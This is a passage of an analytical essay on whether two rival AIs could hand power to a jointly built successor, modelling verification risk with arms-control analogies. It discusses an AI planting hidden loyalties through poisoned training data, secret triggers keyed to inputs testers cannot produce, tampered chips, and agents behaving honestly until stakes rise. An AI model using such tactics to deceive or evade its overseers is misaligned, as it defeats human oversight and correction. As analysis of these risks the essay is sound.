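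None of this helps if B has compromised A. If B's makers slipped doctored text into A's training data, A may have a hidden loyalty that leads it to overlook B's fraud. A could ask an unrelated AI to review its conclusions, but A would still choose the reviewer and decide whether to listen. Joint construction can't solve this problem, but it doesn't create it, because if B controlled A that completely, it could get A's factories without building a successor.

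## How much checking would justify handing over power

No inspection can rule out fraud completely, so A has to decide how much risk to accept, as arms-control negotiators do. In a 1985 book published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass assumes that total certainty is unobtainable and examines how large an evasion would have to be to matter militarily. For A, the acceptable risk depends mainly on what it would get without a merger.

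### The risk A can afford

A simple model with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Let *s* be A's share of everything worth having, and *w* the fraction that a conflict would waste. A then expects s(1 − w) from fighting. If the successor is what both sides approved, A gets *s*. If B has subverted it, A gets nothing. When the probability of subversion is *q*, the merger is worth s(1 − q) to A, so A should merge only if:

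q < w

In the 60-40 merger, a war that wastes 20% would leave A with an expected 0.48. The merger is worth more to A as long as the risk of subversion is below 20%, which is a lenient standard.

But A may have a better alternative than war. Suppose the rivals could divide everything along a border, and would lose only 1% by guarding it and giving up joint projects. A would then get 0.594 without trusting a successor, and the limit on *q* would fall to 1%.

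According to the preface of Krass's book, disagreements about verification often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. By the model, if A believes that war is the only alternative and would waste 20%, yet refuses a merger with a 2% risk, it probably objects to something other than the checks.

The model assumes that A is risk-neutral, meaning it values a 50% chance of two factories as much as one factory for certain. This fits an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but an AI that cares most about its first few galaxies would choose differently. Suppose A's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, so that four times the resources make it only twice as satisfied. It should then accept a risk of only 0.5% if the alternative is a safe division, but it could accept about 31% if the alternative is a war it has a 60% chance of winning, because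 the war is also a gamble.

The model also assumes that A loses everything if subversion occurs. If B could shift the weighting only from 60-40 to 50-50, A would lose a sixth of its share, and the 1% limit would rise to 6%.

### Making fraud a bad bet

The risk of subversion depends on whether B tries to cheat as well as on whether A would notice. Suppose A catches a fraud with probability *d* and calls off the merger, which leaves B with a fallback worth *v*. If A misses the fraud, B takes everything, which counts as 1. Cheating is then worth dv + (1 − d) to B. Honesty is worth B's own share, *s*, so honesty pays when:

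d ≥ (1 − s) / (1 − v)

With B's share of 0.4, the formula gives these results:

| What follows if A catches B | B's fallback | Detection needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|
| B loses everything | 0 | 60% |
| War that wastes 20% | 0.32 | 88% |
| Division that wastes 1% | 0.396 | 99.3% |

A comfortable fallback makes B harder to deter. If the worst outcome for B is a division, B risks losing 0.004 for a chance to gain 0.6, which is 150 times as much.

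A could threaten to go to war if it catches B, which would lower the requirement from 99.3% to 88%. But B may doubt the threat, because A would get less from the war (0.48) than from the division (0.594).

A could also make fraud require more resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a verifiable treaty as a web of provisions that deter cheating, make it costlier and more complicated, or speed up its detection. If B had to give up 5% of everything to attempt fraud, whether or not it succeeded, 91% detection would be enough even with a division to fall back on. But this works only if the fraud requires a great deal of resources, and a hidden microscope laboratory would require far less than 5% of everything.

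Detection helps A only if it deters B from cheating. If B is certain to cheat, A can at best catch the fraud and end up with the fallback it could have had anyway. If the alternative is a division and A has a 99% chance of catching an attempt to cheat, A gains from attempting the merger only if the chance that B will try to cheat is below about 50%. With 90% detection, that chance has to be below about 9%.

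All of this assumes that A finds the fraud before transferring its factories, because A can't act on evidence that turns up after it has shut down.

### One hole among ten checks

Suppose the merger depends on ten checks, from the compiler to the cables between the successor and the factories, and each has a 0.1% chance of having a hole that B knows about and A doesn't. B needs only one such hole, and the chance that at least one exists is about 1%. That already reaches the limit when the alternative is a division.

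For the same reason, A gains little by improving checks that are already good. If nine checks each have a 0.01% chance of a hole and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one hole is just over 20%. Making the nine perfect would only lower that to 20%, while halving the tenth's chance of a hole would lower it to about 10%.

A would also struggle to establish a figure as low as 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than one fraud in a thousand, A would have to stage about 3,000 frauds and catch every one. Even then, it would have tested only the kinds of fraud it had thought of. Some of the results so far are much worse than 0.1%. Inspection with electron microscopes missed three of ten random changes on a 28 nm chip, and equipment costing under $1,000 could extract a key that signs Intel's attestation reports. When A chose at random which processors to take apart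 and which to use, B's best chance was still 1 in 680, or about 0.15%.

A can also design the successor so that fewer checks matter. If A's and B's chips both compute every order and A's factories act only when the results match, A doesn't have to rely on B's chips or their attestation reports for those orders. With four checks instead of ten, A could accept a 0.25% chance of a hole in each.

### Checks that fail together

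Extra checks, like extra compilers, help only to the extent that they don't share a flaw. Suppose A examines each processor in *k* ways, and each way misses an altered processor 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, they all miss it with probability 0.1ᵏ. If there is also a 0.5% chance that B has compromised the computers on which A reads all the results, B escapes detection with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1ᵏ.

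| Number of checks | B escapes if failures are independent | B escapes with a 0.5% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A gains almost nothing from checks beyond the third. If the shared risk were 2%, no number of checks would make the merger better than a division that wastes 1%.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether AI could keep institutions stable for very long periods, makes a similar distinction. Small hardware errors are independent enough that several machines can repeat a calculation and take the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only slowly with the length of the calculation. Repetition doesn't protect against larger interference, such as a meteor that hits the computer and affects every bit at once. A hidden preference for thumbtacks would also affect every copy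 of the successor, so a vote among a thousand copies wouldn't correct it.

A can replace computers it suspects, but it has to check the replacements with other tools, which need checking too. This chain of checks ends at A's own instruments and its knowledge of physics. A neutral inspector wouldn't change that, because A would have to use the same instruments to find out whether the inspector was neutral.

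The United States and the Soviet Union each used its own satellites and other equipment to monitor the other under their arms control treaties. According to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, each then judged for itself whether the other was complying. The treaties created no independent body to collect data or settle disputes, only commissions where the two sides could discuss them.

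A can't test its knowledge of physics for gaps the way it can test a microscope. It can only guess how likely B is to know of an effect unknown to A, perhaps from how far ahead B is in other fields. If A puts the chance above 1%, it should prefer the division, however good its other checks are.

### Handing over in stages

The United States has accepted treaties on much weaker evidence than checks with a 0.1% risk each would provide. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A country that keeps its own army can tolerate missing a few hidden missiles. A can't apply this standard to a complete handover, because one altered processor may be decisive and A can't respond after shutting down.

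A staged transfer would give A time to respond, but the rivals would still have to agree on who is exposed at each stage. SIPRI's *Verification* recounts an earlier staged plan, which Bernard Baruch presented for the United States on 14 June 1946. An international authority would have taken over all phases of the development and use of atomic energy, with its controls taking effect in stages. The first important dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over disarmament was about whether those controls or the elimination of nuclear weapons should come first, rather than how much inspection to have. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, the United States wanted the controls first, and the plan failed.

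Transferring power in stages protects A for less of the process than one might expect. Suppose A has 600 factories and B has 400, and both transfer the same fraction *t* to a successor that secretly serves B. B then controls 400 + 600t factories, counting those it appears to have given away, while A has 600(1 − t). The two are equal when *t* is one sixth, which is when A has handed over 100 factories. A is then no longer the stronger side, and by that point it needs to be nearly as sure of the successor as it would for a single transfer.

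The successor's good behaviour up to that point would be poor evidence, because a successor loyal to B would also run the first 100 factories perfectly. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that when stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. As the stakes rise, they also have fewer future dealings to protect, because wiping out the other players becomes possible.

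A staged transfer is more useful against accidents. A mistake in the successor's code might show up in the first ten factories, and outside researchers might discover a flaw in its processors before the transfer reaches the hundredth. But both sides have to keep their armies for longer, and if that wastes another 1%, it cancels the whole advantage of merging over dividing.

### Giving the successor less power

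A could keep a veto over what the successor does with A's old factories. A subverted successor then couldn't simply turn them against A, so A would lose only part of its share. If the veto kept the loss to a quarter of A's share, the limit on *q* would rise from 1% to 4%.

To use the veto, A has to keep its old agent running, with enough force to enforce a refusal. B will want a veto too, and either side could then delay urgent orders until it got a better deal. The merger would lose one of its main benefits, a single agent that can respond quickly to outside threats. A also has to recognise harmful orders, which is difficult when a delivery of steel looks much the same whether B's engineers will use it to make thumbtacks or missiles.

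A and B could instead limit the successor to enforcing a treaty and keep their own factories. One reader of the 2026 scenario from AI Futures describes Consensus-1 in this role, with robotic police to deal with violators. The rivals would give up the gains from putting every resource to its best use. They might not save much checking either, because a police force that can stop either rival can probably also conquer either one. A could still lose everything if B had subverted that force.

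Leskelä considers an arbitrator with even less power, which would only judge whether each side is sincere. If several similarly capable agents build it together, each can be fairly confident that nobody has secretly biased it. An arbitrator without weapons couldn't conquer either side, though a biased one could mislead one side about the other's intentions.

An arbitrator would have to understand minds that its builders can't. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still can't fully explain its behaviour. Leskelä therefore expects an arbitrator to need far more computing power than the agents it judges, and to keep growing as they do. This might take more resources than the agreements are worth. Using them would be easier to justify if the rivals needed the arbitrator only during a short, unstable period at the beginning.

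### Checking again after the handover

Forethought suggests several ways to keep an AI-run institution faithful to its original goals. The institution could reset its AIs often to a well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the facts, and compare their conclusions. Other AIs could test a suspect AI by holding thousands of separate conversations with copies of it, or look inside it for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested.

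These methods suit an institution that fears gradual drift. They help A less if B planted something at the beginning, because a reset would restore B's change too. Forethought also acknowledges that an AI could misbehave only on inputs that it can recognise but its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. B could generate such a number by multiplying two large primes, keep the primes secret, and use them later as a signal. Forethought proposes supervising the AI whenever such an input appears, or examining its internal workings.

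Somebody also has to act on the results. If A and B have both shut down, only the successor and its copies remain to run the tests. If A leaves inspectors behind with enough power to stop the successor, A has kept a veto, with the drawbacks that brings.

Small risks also build up over long periods. If the successor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of turning against A's goals, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a million years. To keep the total below 1%, the yearly risk would have to be below one in 100 million.

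### Whether advanced AIs could manage it

Wei Dai, who later proposed joint construction, has long been optimistic. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with not knowing what the other knows. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but they have to keep making their employees work for the new company's goals. AIs could avoid this because their successor would want what they designed it to want. They would need to check it only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

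Forethought similarly concludes that groups with conflicting values could design AIs that represent a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it, so the groups would not have to trust each other's promises. If most of the world's powers agreed to set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Forethought considers the arguments about storing goals and surviving disasters solid, but is less sure that developers can give AIs the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, it thinks it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But it mostly imagines a dominant institution whose testers are on its side and at least as capable as the AIs they test. Two rivals have neither advantage at the moment of handover, because some of the testers work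 for B and B may be more capable than A.

Sceptics reply that any code one AI shows another may be fake, and that more capable AIs will produce better fakes. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) adds that even genuine code may reveal little, and compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai replied that AIs could still build a successor together, much more easily than humans could do anything comparable.

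Joint construction answers the worry about fake code, but B may still be able to fake what A sees of the physical machine.

Greater capability helps both the inspector and the cheat, so the outcome depends on the gap between them. Leskelä warns that even a local blind spot might let one AI hide its intentions from another. An AI could also change something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection, and the inspection wouldn't reveal the change.

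The gap can also hurt a stronger party that is honest. Gatlen compares the weaker AI's position to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them. Suppose B, the weaker side, has a share of 0.4 and thinks there is a 5% chance that A will subvert the successor. B can get 0.396 from a division, so it will merge only if A offers it at least 0.417. That leaves A with at most 0.583, less than the 0.594 it would get from the division. The deal fails even if A never meant to cheat, so A has good reason to let B inspect everything.

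### Whether they would need a successor

The economist Robin Hanson thinks ordinary law might be enough. As quoted in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he hopes future robots will keep the peace among themselves with the same laws and property rights that protect humans. Dai replies there that AIs that can merge would have no reason to use law with each other.

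Dai's answer assumes that merging takes few resources, and the limit on *q* shows that the answer depends heavily on this assumption. If law or a border keeps the waste down to 1%, the rivals have little to gain from a merger and need extremely good checks to make it worthwhile. A division also requires much less checking, because each rival keeps its weapons and can respond if the other breaks the agreement.

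Gatlen proposes a lottery as an alternative. In his example, a war would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger one in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker one in control. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with an 80% chance that the stronger survives and a 20% chance that the weaker does. This doubles each AI's chance of surviving, and nobody has to design or check a new mind. But each would have to confirm that the draw was fair and that the loser had really deleted itself. The winner would have to search for hidden copies everywhere the loser had ever had a computer.

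A division may not last. Leskelä cites theories of international relations in which states struggle to avoid war indefinitely because they cannot reliably commit to peace, and they waste resources on arms races in the meantime. Suppose a division initially wastes 1% and carries a 0.1% chance each year of a war that destroys 20% of everything. Over a thousand years, the chance of war is about 63%, and the total expected waste is about 13.5%. A could then accept a 13.5% risk of subversion instead of 1%, so a merger that would be far too dangerous compared with a permanent peace might be safer than a division that could end in war.
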